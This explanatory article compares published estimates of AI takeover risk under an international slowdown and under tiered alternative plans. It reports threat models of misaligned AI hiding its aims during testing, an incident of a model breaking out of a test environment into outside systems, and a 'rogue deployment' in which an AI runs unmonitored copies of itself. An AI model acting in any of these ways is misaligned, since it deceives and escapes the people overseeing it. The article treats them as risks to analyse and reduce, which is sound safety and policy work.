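# The catastrophe risk that plan authors expect to remain after a successful international AI slowdown

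## What is meant by the risk that remains after a successful slowdown?

An international AI slowdown is a proposed agreement among governments, chiefly those of the United States and China, to develop the most capable AI systems more slowly than companies and states would if they kept racing one another. Its proponents want the extra years for research into making such systems safe, but they do not expect those years to remove the danger. The remaining risk is the probability that a catastrophe happens even after the slowdown succeeds. Authors who have estimated this risk put it between 7% and roughly 30% if governments adopt a verified slowdown of about ten years. Their estimates are not directly comparable, because they differ in what they count as a catastrophe and because "a successful slowdown" can mean at least three things.

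### Why some researchers want to slow down

The worry starts from a forecast that AI companies will probably build systems smarter than humans within one to ten years. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario and policy proposal with six authors, made this forecast in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads AI Futures Project, puts the odds at even that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. He gives two reasons in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview. First, the length of coding tasks that AI agents can finish alone, measured by the time a person would need, has grown exponentially for years. Second, OpenAI's revenue has roughly tripled each year, and a few more years of that growth would bring sums that only a company automating much of the economy could earn. The revenue argument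 is weaker because fast growth tends to slow, and Kokotajlo himself expects Anthropic's even faster revenue growth to do so.

Automated research matters because AI systems that do AI research could build better successors, which would do the research even faster. This is usually called an intelligence explosion, and it is expected to produce superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at everything. In *The Problem*, a statement of the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades off. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *AI 2027* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also all predicted human-level general AI within five years.

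Fast progress is more alarming because developers cannot directly choose an AI system's goals. They train a system and then look at how it behaves. Alignment, the work of getting a system's goals and behaviour to match what people intend, remains an unsolved problem. Bensinger and colleagues argue that AI progress does not stop at the human level, that superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. They can support the first claim with the example of Go, where within a year programs went from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one. The claim about wrong goals is harder to support with past examples. Kokotajlo takes it seriously because testing may not expose the fault, since a clever system that understands its own situation could hide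 its aims until it no longer had a reason to.

Kokotajlo also cites a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to score well on the test. This is good evidence that developers cannot reliably keep a capable system within the limits they set, but much weaker evidence that such a system would try to seize power, because the model's goal seems to have been short-term. Kokotajlo grants this, but he expects longer tasks to bring longer-term goals.

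These authors most fear a misaligned takeover, in which AI systems seize most power against the intentions of the people who built them. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues. Other researchers estimate the chance of extinction instead. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Bensinger and colleagues quote two estimates that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, gave at different times, 10% within twenty years and more than 50%. Takeover and extinction are different events, since AI systems could take power and leave people alive, and people could use AI to kill one another without any takeover.

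### What a slowdown would do

The most detailed proposal is AI 2040's Plan A, which relies on controlling compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI. Only a few companies design or make these chips, and most existing ones are in data centres too large to hide. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes the steps and is by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side may inspect. The AI 2040 project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. The rest could be used in a covert project, a secret AI programme that breaches the agreement.

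With inspection in place, the two governments raise a common ceiling on AI capability step by step and require companies to publish their research. Each country regulates its own companies, without a global regulator, and can see what the other permits. A developer who wants to go further would need a convincing safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or use. In the mid-2030s everyone pauses at systems about as good as the best human experts. Guards, monitoring and isolation are supposed to keep these systems under control even if their goals are somewhat wrong, while vast numbers of them work on alignment. People let AI go further only after that work has succeeded. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it otherwise would have.

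A handoff comes near the end of this sequence, when people entrust safety research or key decisions to AI systems and can no longer easily take them back. Until then, the plan is meant to keep everything reversible. Chips would keep accumulating during the slowdown, and this stock, called the compute overhang, would make a renewed race faster than the old one. The plan therefore calls for each side to be able to destroy the chips built since the deal.

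The scenario includes two pauses, one of about six months in 2029 while the inspectors set up and another in the 2030s, so Semafor was partly right to call the proposal a temporary pause. Between the pauses, growth speeds up until the economy doubles in size every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. People would spend much of the slowdown living among expert-level AI systems, which is itself a source of risk.

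Other proposals would stop more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, proposes that a coalition led by the same two countries halt dangerous advances while leaving current AI applications available.

### Tiered plans and their letters

A tiered plan is a set of plans ordered by how much political will and time for safety work each assumes. The best-known set is in Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months for safety work. In Plan D, a small team does this work inside a company that mostly does not care about it, and in Plan E, hardly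 anyone attempts it. Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover for each plan, from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

Each tier describes a state of the world, and the number beside it is a guess at the risk of catastrophe in that state. A safety team inside a company cannot choose Plan A, for example, because it cannot bring about ten years of international cooperation.

AI 2040 also has lettered plans, but its letters mean different things, so a letter means little unless its source is named. In AI 2040, the letters stand for choices facing a US president in about 2028. Plan D is the default, an unrestrained race. Under Plan C, the United States slows down by a few months, as much as it can without losing its lead over China. Plan B adds action against Chinese AI, such as sabotage, to gain more time. Plan S ("shut it all down") is an indefinite halt to frontier development. So Greenblatt's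 Plan B is a long American lead, however obtained, while AI 2040's Plan B is an open conflict. The two Plans A are closer, since both involve international cooperation and roughly a decade, but only AI 2040's version includes published research and destroyable chips. Greenblatt co-wrote AI 2040 with five others, so the mismatch does not reflect two opposed camps. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's launch post, one reader argued for a further "Plan A*", which restricts the supply of chips and lets algorithms improve.

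### A risk that depends on a condition

Suppose a climbing club has a 20% chance of weather good enough to attempt a summit, and 10% of attempts end in an accident. The 10% is a conditional probability because it assumes that the club makes an attempt. The probability that the club both makes an attempt and has an accident is 20% × 10%, or 2%. A worse forecast lowers the 2% but doesn't change the 10%, which is the figure that matters to a climber deciding whether to set out.

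The remaining risk, such as the 10% figure, is the probability of catastrophe given that governments have adopted an international slowdown. The probability that they adopt one is a separate estimate. 80,000 Hours gives both numbers in the summary of its interview: a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A happens, and roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe if it does. Multiplying them gives a 0.75–3% chance that the world adopts the plan and suffers a catastrophe anyway. The overall risk of catastrophe is higher, because most of the danger lies in futures without a deal. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has since revised his view of how likely adoption is, which does not require changing the 15% estimate.

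The separation is less clean than in the climbing case, because the reasons for a deal may affect how it turns out. The AI Futures Project has run about a hundred tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of governments, companies and AI systems. In perhaps four of them, the players agreed to an international shutdown because a rogue AI was already loose on the internet, so the slowdown began with a serious danger already present. In about ten other games, the organisers stipulated at the start that the US and China had informally agreed to something like Plan A, and these games went much better on average. "The risk given a slowdown" could mean the risk in the worlds where a slowdown is likely to happen, including those with a rogue AI, or the risk in today's world if a slowdown were added to it. An author who means the first should, other things equal, give a higher number.

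### Three senses of success

In the weakest sense, a slowdown succeeds when governments sign the agreement and begin to carry it out. A risk estimate that assumes only this has to include the chance that the agreement later collapses. Past arms control agreements give some idea of how long one might last. According to Astral Codex Ten, the START treaties between Washington and Moscow held for decades before their suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

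Success could also mean that the agreement lasts for its intended term. An estimate made on this assumption excludes the risk of collapse and will usually be lower, though even a decade of compliance doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In one of the Plan A games, the players cut the compute available for AI for several years but learned little about alignment, partly because few people could work with the systems. Then a new administration lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over.

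In the most demanding sense, a slowdown succeeds only if the agreement lasts until safe systems exist, however long that takes. Scher and colleagues build their proposal on this sense, since their halt ends only when development can proceed without the risks they list. AI 2040's Plan A likewise allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment stays unsolved. This definition excludes much of the takeover risk, but in practice the agreement would last until regulators *judged* that systems were safe, and they might be wrong. Kokotajlo considers such a misjudgment the most likely way for Plan A to fail after adoption, followed by a breakdown of the deal. Since he counts breakdown among the plan's failures, his 15% is presumably conditional only on adoption.

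### The remaining risk as a sum

It helps to write the pieces down. Take misaligned takeover as the catastrophe, assume that governments have adopted a slowdown, and let

- $h$ be the probability that the agreement holds until its members jointly decide to build superintelligence,
- $r_h$ be the probability of a takeover if it holds,
- $r_b$ be the probability of a takeover if it breaks down first.

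The remaining risk of takeover, $R$, is then

$$R = h\,r_h + (1-h)\,r_b .$$

A regulator's mistaken approval and an undiscovered covert project both belong in $r_h$, because the agreement is still in force when they happen. The overhang of chips belongs in $r_b$. An estimate measures $R$ if it assumes only that an agreement is signed, and roughly $r_h$ if it also assumes that the agreement lasts.

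$R$ is a weighted average of $r_h$ and $r_b$, so it always lies between them. If breakdown is the more dangerous case, as nearly everyone assumes, diplomacy cannot push $R$ below $r_h$. Alignment research done under the agreement cannot push it below $(1-h)\,r_b$ unless the findings also make a renewed race safer. Two people can also arrive at the same $R$ and still disagree about nearly every practical question, because one trusts the treaty and doubts the alignment research while the other does the reverse.

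Catastrophes that people cause need a separate term. Let $m$ be the probability, given adoption, that people cause a catastrophe and no misaligned takeover occurs. Because $m$ excludes the futures already counted in $R$, the total risk is $R + m$. In another of the Plan A games, the players had solved alignment and the AIs obeyed their owners, but the US president used the AIs to become a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. That outcome counts toward $m$, not $R$. Kokotajlo's list of the five main dangers of superintelligence puts loss of control first. The other four (concentration of power, a third world war, mass unemployment, and misuse by terrorists or criminals) belong to $m$ to the extent that they end in catastrophe. Greenblatt's 7% covers only AI takeover, so it is an estimate of $R$. Kokotajlo's 15% is described as the risk of "total catastrophe", which could also include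 some of $m$.

The chance of avoiding catastrophe is $1 - (R + m)$, which is not the same as the chance that things go well. AI 2040 uses "great future" to mean a very good long-run outcome, and a world could avoid both takeover and dictatorship but still fall far short of that.

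## What did the 2025 tiered plans estimate, and on what assumptions?

The 7% estimate comes from an October 2025 post on the risk of misaligned takeover by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The post considers five cases, from the most favourable, an international slowdown (Plan A, 7%), to Plan E (75%). *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 post by the head of the think tank CeSIA, reports Greenblatt's estimate for Plan D as about 45%. The estimates for Plans B and C lie between those for A and D.

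These are tentative personal judgements. Zvi notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Greenblatt ranked second of 413 entries in a forecasting contest on AI developments in 2025. That is a reason to trust his sense of how fast AI is moving, but a weaker reason to trust the 7%, because nobody has ever been able to check a forecast about takeover under a ten-year treaty.

### What each tier assumes

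Greenblatt's Plan A uses the ten years for heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly matching people to far surpassing them. AI would keep improving throughout the decade, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

The main argument for letting AI improve at all is that stronger systems, under tight control, can do safety research much faster than people can, and that speed matters if the agreement might not last. Critics respond that an AI capable of the hardest safety research may already be too dangerous to rely on. Nate Soares of MIRI makes a related objection to AI 2040's Plan A, which uses the same method. Zvi quotes him as expecting people who work with AIs on alignment to converge on wrong answers and to push ahead when they should back off. A risk estimate as low as 7% makes sense only if people mostly avoid these mistakes.

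Under Plan B, American developers spend one to three years on safety while their rivals catch up. Once their lead is gone, they must either go ahead with whatever they have learned or let someone else go first. Plan A provides a decade in which nobody is catching up as long as the agreement holds, so each year is worth more on average than a year under Plan B.

Plan C's two to nine months are too short for people to solve alignment themselves, so the leading company aims to quickly hand the safety work over to AI systems, even if the arrangement is "janky". In the podcast interview *Ryan Greenblatt on the 4 most likely ways for AI to take over*, Greenblatt describes one way the handoff could go wrong. The company is still trying to oversee the AI, but the AI is writing so much of the code, and so much is happening at once, that it could run unmonitored copies of itself on the company's computers,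 which he calls a "rogue deployment". A company with only a few months to spare would have to prevent this with whatever safeguards it had ready.

Greenblatt and a co-author have since written a plan for a responsible company in AI 2040's version of Plan C, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises. The plan includes notes on how the company's decisions should change if events don't go as expected. They call it a very rough draft.

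In Plan D, the company has no lead that it can use for safety work. Its small safety team uses a limited share of the compute to try to extract useful safety research from the AI systems and prepare a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. The CeSIA post describes this as roughly today's world, with maybe ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. *Ten people on the inside*, an essay on this situation, argues that such a group could substantially reduce the risk from its company. It also recommends research that outsiders can do for the company to adopt, because far more people who worry about catastrophe will be outside the company than inside it.

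According to the same essay, if many companies deploy powerful AI at the same time, some of them will very likely be careless. This complicates the tiers, because the leading company could behave as in Plan C while several others behave as in Plan D or E. A single letter describes such a world well only if the leader's conduct largely determines the outcome.

In Plan E there is almost no safety effort to improve, so Greenblatt recommends working on political will instead.

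### How much each step removes

Moving from Plan D to Plan A lowers the risk by 38 percentage points, or about 84%. Moving from Plan E to Plan D lowers it by 30 points, or 40%. The step from E to D seems much easier, since it takes about ten people and some compute rather than an agreement between rival powers.

A remark by Buck Shlegeris, who works with Greenblatt at Redwood, may explain why so small an effort would do so much. *The current bottleneck is political will* quotes him as saying that five years ago he thought resolving misalignment would take some deep new insight. He now thinks that about forty measures, none of which seems very hard, would probably remove much of the problem. But he has also become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will have the time or desire to adopt. If he is right, a team that gets even a few of these measures adopted could make a large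 difference.

The CeSIA post supports this with ratings from SaferAI, which assesses companies' safety practices. The best company scores 35%, while one that adopted every good practice found at any company would score 59%, so companies are leaving known measures unused. The ratings give little evidence of how far those measures would reduce the risk of takeover, because they are based on practices rather than outcomes.

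The 38-point difference in risk between Plan D and Plan A may not be due entirely to the change of plan, because the reasons governments sign a treaty also matter. They might sign because alignment had turned out to be frighteningly hard, in which case the treaty would reduce risk by more than 38 points. Or they might sign because they were unusually competent, in which case some of the 38 points would be due to their competence.

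### The overall risk

The overall risk is a weighted average, like $R$, but taken over the five tiers. If $p_i$ is the chance of tier $i$ and $r_i$ is the risk of takeover in it, the overall risk is

$$T = p_A r_A + p_B r_B + p_C r_C + p_D r_D + p_E r_E .$$

Greenblatt also gave an unconditional probability of misaligned takeover, about 35%, in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* with Shlegeris. This is 10 percentage points below his figure for Plan D, so he must expect a fair chance of something better than Plan D.

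It is possible to work out how large that chance has to be. Let $q$ be the combined probability of Plans A, B and C. The risk in those worlds is at least 7%, and in the others it is at least 45%, so

$$35 \ge 7q + 45(1-q), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q \ge \tfrac{10}{38} \approx 26\%.$$

This is a minimum that assumes every better world gets a full international slowdown and Plan E never happens. If the better worlds instead have an average risk of 20%, $q$ has to be 40%, and if Plan E also has a 10% chance, $q$ has to be a little over half. The calculation treats the podcast and the post as expressing one consistent view, which is only roughly safe because the numbers were given on different occasions. Still, it shows that the 35% figure already depends on a good deal of improvement. If Plan D is today's world and nothing changes, the figure to use is 45%.

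Plan A contributes very little to the total risk. 80,000 Hours gives something like AI 2040's Plan A a 5–20% chance, so a 7% risk under that plan adds 0.35 to 1.4 percentage points. Most of the 35 points must come from worlds without a slowdown.

### What the 7% leaves out

In the podcast, Greenblatt raises his overall figure from 35% for misaligned takeover to about 50% when he includes other AI catastrophes, such as an authoritarian takeover or a power grab by people who then do terrible things. The 50% covers only outcomes that destroy much of the future's value, so he excludes a dictator who later gives up power and an AI that takes over but turns out to be fairly reasonable. Since this excludes some of the takeovers in the 35%, the other catastrophes must account for at least 15 points of the 50%.

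Those 15 points are an average over all the tiers, and Plan A is a small part of that average, so adding them to the 7% would not give Plan A's total risk. Plan A's own figure could be lower than 15 points, because a treaty with strong inspection might make a power grab harder. It could also be higher, because the treaty might give a few governments control over the most powerful technology in the world.

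The other 93% also includes disappointing outcomes. Greenblatt guesses that a future in which people keep control, stay sane and live mostly under governments about as democratic as France's would achieve only 10–20% of its potential value, mainly because people wouldn't think very hard about what to do with the resources of space. This guess depends heavily on his own values, and readers who would be happy with such a future can ignore it. But it explains why Shlegeris says that takeover accounts for only part of his uncertainty about how good the future will be.

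### Why most effort should go to Plans C and D

Greenblatt gives Plan A by far the lowest risk, but he concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D. He stresses the role of AI companies' staff and leaders.

The weighted sum helps explain this. Making a tier safer lowers the overall risk by the chance of that tier times the reduction in its risk. Eliminating Plan A's entire 7% risk would lower the overall risk by at most 1.4 percentage points, using a 20% chance of Plan A, the top of the 80,000 Hours range. If Plan D had an illustrative 40% chance, lowering its risk from 45% to 40% would lower the overall risk by 2 points, and most of Plan D's risk would still remain to be reduced.

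Preparation done now is also most valuable in scenarios with the least time. With ten years of international cooperation, researchers can invent many of the methods they need after the agreement begins. A company with a four-month lead will have to use methods that already exist, and a team of ten with little compute can use only those that need little labor or compute.

However, this argument compares ways of making each tier safer and takes the probability of each tier as given. *The current bottleneck is political will* objects that the framework treats political will as fixed, when people can change it. In the same sum, each percentage point of probability moved from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.38 points. Moving five points would lower it by 1.9, almost the same as the improvement to Plan D in the example above. (The gain would be smaller using Greenblatt's later estimate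 for AI 2040, about 19% risk under Plan A.) So the choice between safety research and advocacy depends mostly on which of these changes is easier to bring about, which the risk estimates don't show.

The CeSIA post argues that advocacy is neglected compared with research. By its count, US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Forty members of Congress, or 7%, have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and that number has doubled roughly every five and a half months. Only about three have gone much further, including Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who introduced a bill that would require developers to test frontier systems for loss of control before release.

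The post's own evidence on persuasion is less encouraging. In a study of long doorstep conversations, which the post calls the gold standard, ten minutes of talk shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. The post responds that policymakers need to hear the same message many times from independent people, and that most have not yet heard it once. That seems right, but public discussion of a risk is a long way from a treaty with China, and a rising count of speeches doesn't show how much more likely a treaty has become. The post also discloses that its author runs an organisation that does this kind of advocacy.

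Greenblatt is closer to this position than his advice on Plans C and D might suggest. He gave feedback on the post, and he already recommends building political will for worlds headed towards Plan E. In a July 2026 comment that Zvi reproduces, he wrote that AI 2040's Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but that pushing for something like it seems worthwhile, because a partial or badly executed version would still help, particularly if it kept the verification and transparency. The CeSIA post likewise argues that the world doesn't have to jump from Plan D to Plan A, because each increase in political will along the way would reduce the risk.

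## What risk do the authors of AI 2040 give their own plan?

In AI 2040, Greenblatt and five co-authors set out a specific slowdown, Plan A, and put the chance of a misaligned takeover under it at between 19% and 30%. Greenblatt's 7% estimate, published nine months earlier, applied more broadly to any world with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work.

In the scenario, AI would fully automate AI research in 2030 if nobody intervened. When the work began, project lead Thomas Larsen thought there was about an even chance of this happening by 2030. In 2029 a US president proposes a deal, and China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. During the first year, the owners of large data centres declare what they have bought and sold, and new training stops while existing models remain available to customers. Research restarts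 in 2030, the long pause at expert level begins in 2035, and development towards superintelligence starts in 2040.

Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the change would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Even so, in the AI 2040 story Plan A works "albeit imperfectly and only in the nick of time", a phrase quoted by Hamamoto (2026) in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide to the scenario and its supplements for business readers. The story is only one way that events could go once governments sign, so a risk estimate also has to cover the others, including those in which regulators make mistakes or the deal falls apart.

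### How the plans compare

In *Comparing Possible Plans*, a supplement the AI Futures Project published with the scenario, co-author Eli Lifland estimates how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. The table gives his figures as Hamamoto reports them. The second column is the time between the first AI that can automate coding and the first AI that could take over. The last column is the range of odds that five of the authors give each plan of happening.

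| AI 2040 plan | Time to takeover-capable AI | Misaligned takeover avoided | Risk of takeover | Great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China | about 2–3 years | 50% | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company slows down | about 1.1 years | 40% | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
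| D: race | about 1 year | 25% | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland splits AI 2040's Plan C in two. Under C+, the US government uses regulation to slow US companies by at least two months. Under plain C, the leading company slows down by at least a month without such regulation. Plan B also has two versions. One includes physical attacks on China's AI programme and gains about three years. The other is limited to cyberattacks and similar measures and gains about two. Lifland doesn't score Plan S, the indefinite halt.

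The 42% is Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future. The other 30 points in the 72% cover futures in which people avoid a takeover but end up with something less than great. Hamamoto's guide at first misreported the 42% as the team's estimate of the plan's chance of success, and he corrected this about ten weeks later.

The percentages are also medians across implementations. Governments could carry out a verified slowdown well or badly, and Lifland gives the risk for a middling attempt. The overall risk once governments adopt the plan is the average across possible attempts, which would be higher than Lifland's 28% if the worst attempts are very bad, and lower if the best ones are nearly safe. For example, if there were three equally likely ways to carry out the plan, with takeover risks of 10%, 28% and 70%, the median would be 28% but the average would be 36%.

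He writes that he is "very much not confident" in the exact estimates but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. These statements are compatible because if he has misjudged how hard alignment is, he has probably misjudged it for every plan, so the estimates would all shift in the same direction and the ranking would stay the same.

Differences in risk between the plans seem to depend more on how people behave than on how much time they have. Moving from Plan D to Plan C adds only about five weeks but lowers Lifland's takeover risk by 15 points, while the physical version of Plan B adds a year and a half to C+ and lowers the risk by only five. Five weeks alone can't explain a 15-point drop. Companies may devote as little as 1% of their resources to safety under Plan D, whereas under Plan C the leading company deliberately gives up part of its lead to work on safety.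 A company willing to do that is probably more careful in other ways. Plan B gains its extra time through a conflict, and some of that time is presumably less useful because both countries are working in secret and afraid of each other.

The authors have also worked much harder on Plan A than on its rivals. In *Plan A*, a blog post from the day after the launch, Larsen (2026) writes that nobody has publicly worked through any other proposal in nearly as much depth, and that a plan nobody has tried to write out concretely is more likely to contain hidden difficulties. AI 2040 has only short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, so if Larsen is right, the estimates for Plans B and C may be too optimistic. But the estimates could just as easily be biased in Plan A's favor, since the authors had spent most of a year on it by the time they published a comparison in which it came first.

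### Why the authors agree more about a slowdown than about a race

Lifland's co-authors disagree widely about the risk, which his table does not show. For the Plan C that the scenario describes, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of a misaligned takeover at roughly 70%, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about 50%, Brendan Halstead at about a third, and Greenblatt at about 20%. Under Plan D, estimates range from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Kokotajlo). Under Plan A, the range narrows to 19–30%, according to Hamamoto.

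The authors' estimates also come closer together when measured as odds. This check matters because a spread in percentage points can shrink merely because all the numbers are getting close to zero. Under Plan D, the most pessimistic author's odds of takeover are 11 times the most optimistic author's (9 to 1 compared with about 0.8 to 1). The ratio is about nine under Plan C and less than two under Plan A.

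The obvious explanation is time. Someone who thinks that alignment takes six months and someone who thinks that it takes four years will disagree about a one-year race, but both will feel fairly relaxed about a long slowdown. This is part of the answer, but a rough calculation suggests that it can't be all of it. Plan D lasts about a year, and Kokotajlo gives it a 10% chance of avoiding takeover, while Greenblatt gives it 55%. Suppose that Plan A simply offered six such years, each with the same independent chance of success. The probability that all six fail would be

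$$0.9^6 \approx 53\% \quad\text{for Kokotajlo,}\qquad 0.45^6 \approx 0.8\% \quad\text{for Greenblatt.}$$

Kokotajlo and Greenblatt are at most 11 points apart on Plan A, but this calculation would put them 52 points apart, which is further than they are on the race. Kokotajlo is much more hopeful about Plan A than the calculation predicts, and Greenblatt is much less hopeful.

Kokotajlo's side of the gap is fairly easy to explain. To bring his risk down to 30%, six years under Plan A would have to be as useful as about eleven years of racing, which makes each year almost twice as useful. That is a modest requirement for a plan that publishes the research and, by Lifland's estimate, gives safety work a million researcher-years instead of 200. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo treats the kind of work as more important than the number of years. He expects even a decade would be too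 short if only people did the research, but he finds it plausible that a vast number of honest, human-level AI researchers could finish it in a few years. A race would give people little time to find out whether their AI researchers were honest.

If time were all that mattered, Greenblatt's risk under Plan A would be below 1%, so nearly all of his 19% must come from something that extra years don't fix. Part of it may be alignment itself. The six chances aren't independent, because failure in the first year would suggest that the problem is hard and that failure in the second year is likely too. But this wouldn't explain why the authors agree, since they seem to disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. A better explanation is that much of the risk under Plan A comes from governments. Regulators might approve a dangerous system, or the deal might break down. People with very different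 views on alignment can still make similar guesses about both.

The estimates also agree partly because the authors worked together for about a year and discussed the same failure modes, so their estimates are far from independent. People also tend to sign a plan only if they think well of it. A researcher who expected Plan A to end in takeover 60% of the time might have recommended something else, so their estimate would be missing from the range. The 19–30% range therefore shows only how much the plan's own authors disagree, and the range among all well-informed people must be wider.

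Even team members who give similar risk estimates can disagree about what makes the plan safe. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he had pushed hard for companies to publish all their research, while some of his co-authors thought a more ordinary form of auditing would probably be enough. The final plan includes full publication, so this disagreement hardly affects their estimates for it. It would matter a great deal if governments adopted the slowdown but dropped the transparency, which Kokotajlo thinks is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen.

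Kokotajlo's and Greenblatt's estimates also imply very different benefits from a deal. Moving from Plan D to Plan A lowers takeover risk by at least 60 percentage points in Kokotajlo's estimates and by 26 in Greenblatt's. Greenblatt seems to see almost no benefit in Plan A over Plan C, since he puts the risk at about 19% under Plan A and about 20% under Plan C.

That last comparison is probably misleading, because the authors gave the Plan C figures for the scenario's own version of that plan, while the Plan A range goes with Lifland's supplement. Lifland's own estimate is about 50% for the scenario's Plan C, but his median in the supplement is 60%. If Greenblatt's figure rose by the same amount, Plan A would lower his estimate by about 11 points. This is still a modest benefit, so someone with his view of takeover would need other reasons to strongly prefer Plan A. Kokotajlo offers one,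 arguing that the plan would be worth having even if AI systems were easy to control, because it makes an AI-backed dictatorship less likely.

### Reconciling 7%, 15% and 19–30%

Anyone who looks up the risk that remains under "Plan A" will find at least four answers from members of the same small group.

| Estimate | Whose | Catastrophe | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Greenblatt, October 2025 | AI takeover | Strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work |
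| 15% | Kokotajlo, July 2026 | "Total catastrophe" | AI 2040's Plan A happens |
| 19–30% | Individual authors of AI 2040, 2026 | Misaligned takeover | Governments attempt AI 2040's Plan A |
| 28% | Lifland, 2026 | Misaligned takeover | Governments attempt AI 2040's Plan A from early 2029 and do a middling job |

Greenblatt gave both the lowest figure and the low end of the range, going from 7% to about 19% in less than a year. His other estimates don't suggest that he became more worried about AI in general. In 2025 he put the risk under his own Plan D at about 45%, and he gives the same figure for AI 2040's Plan D. The two Plan Ds are similar, since both describe a race with a small safety effort and are distinct from Plan E, a race with almost none. If Greenblatt's view of racing hasn't changed, the extra 12 points probably come from his assumptions about the slowdown.

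Greenblatt defined his 2025 tier by its ten years of safety work, so a world in which the deal collapsed after three years would hardly belong in it. In the notation used earlier, the 7% is close to $r_h$, the risk if the agreement holds. The newer figure covers an attempt at Plan A, which might collapse, so it is closer to $R$. The two can be put into one equation. If the agreement holds with probability $h$, and a collapse brings back the 45% risk of an ordinary race, then

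$$7h + 45(1-h) = 19, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = \tfrac{26}{38} \approx 68\%.$$

So Greenblatt's two figures are consistent if he thinks the deal has about a one-in-three chance of breaking down or being run too badly to count. That seems reasonable for a treaty between the United States and China, but he has not said he believes it. The calculation also leaves out some other differences. For example, Lifland's middling attempt gives about six years between automated coding and takeover-capable AI, which may be less time than Greenblatt had in mind in 2025.

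Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2040, puts the risk of "total catastrophe" at 15%, which is harder to reconcile with the 19–30% range for misaligned takeover. If that range includes his own estimate, he thinks a takeover is more likely than a total catastrophe. Both estimates can be right if AI systems might take power and still treat people tolerably, as Greenblatt also allows. If all of the 15% came from takeovers, between half (15/30) and about four fifths (15/19) of takeovers would be total catastrophes. The share would be smaller if people caused some of those catastrophes.

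He may also have been thinking of a better-run plan. When the interviewer asked whether people would solve alignment given enough time, he answered that they probably would if they did Plan A really well, whereas Lifland's 28% is for a middling attempt. But the authors write in the project's FAQ, which Hamamoto quotes, that "even a good implementation will incur significant existential risk".

The 15% may also be a looser number. The 80,000 Hours summary gives it as "roughly" 15%, alongside a comparison with Russian roulette, where one chamber in six is a risk of about 17%. A rough figure from a long conversation could differ by five or ten points from an estimate made for a written comparison, even if Kokotajlo hadn't changed his mind. The most important of these explanations is probably that the two estimates use different definitions of catastrophe, because that difference would remain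 even if he had chosen both numbers carefully.

Each figure is useful for a different question. A government that is worried about takeover and deciding whether to attempt a verified slowdown should look at the 19–30%, because it can't know in advance that the deal will last. The 7% is a better guide to the danger that would remain if the deal did last and people used the decade well. Most readers probably want to know how likely everything is to go terribly wrong. The 15% comes closest to answering that, but it is the least precisely defined of the three.

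### The odds that it happens

The authors think their plan will probably not happen. Hamamoto reports that the five who gave estimates put its chances at 3–15%, while the 80,000 Hours summary gives 5–20%. The wording probably explains much of the difference. The higher range is for Plan A "or something like it", while the lower range is for a narrower outcome, a verified international slowdown with full research transparency. A deal with ordinary inspections and secret research might count towards the higher range but not the lower one.

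All five consider Plan D the most likely path. Larsen gives it 50%, Kokotajlo and Dean 30%, Greenblatt 28% and Lifland 25%. None of them treats an all-out race as inevitable, and everyone except Larsen puts most of the probability on the other plans and on outcomes the table doesn't cover. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he thinks any major deal with China is unlikely, as is any policy that makes the companies go significantly slower than they could. The AI Futures Project recommended Plan A as plausible enough to aim for, which is consistent with odds of 3–15%.

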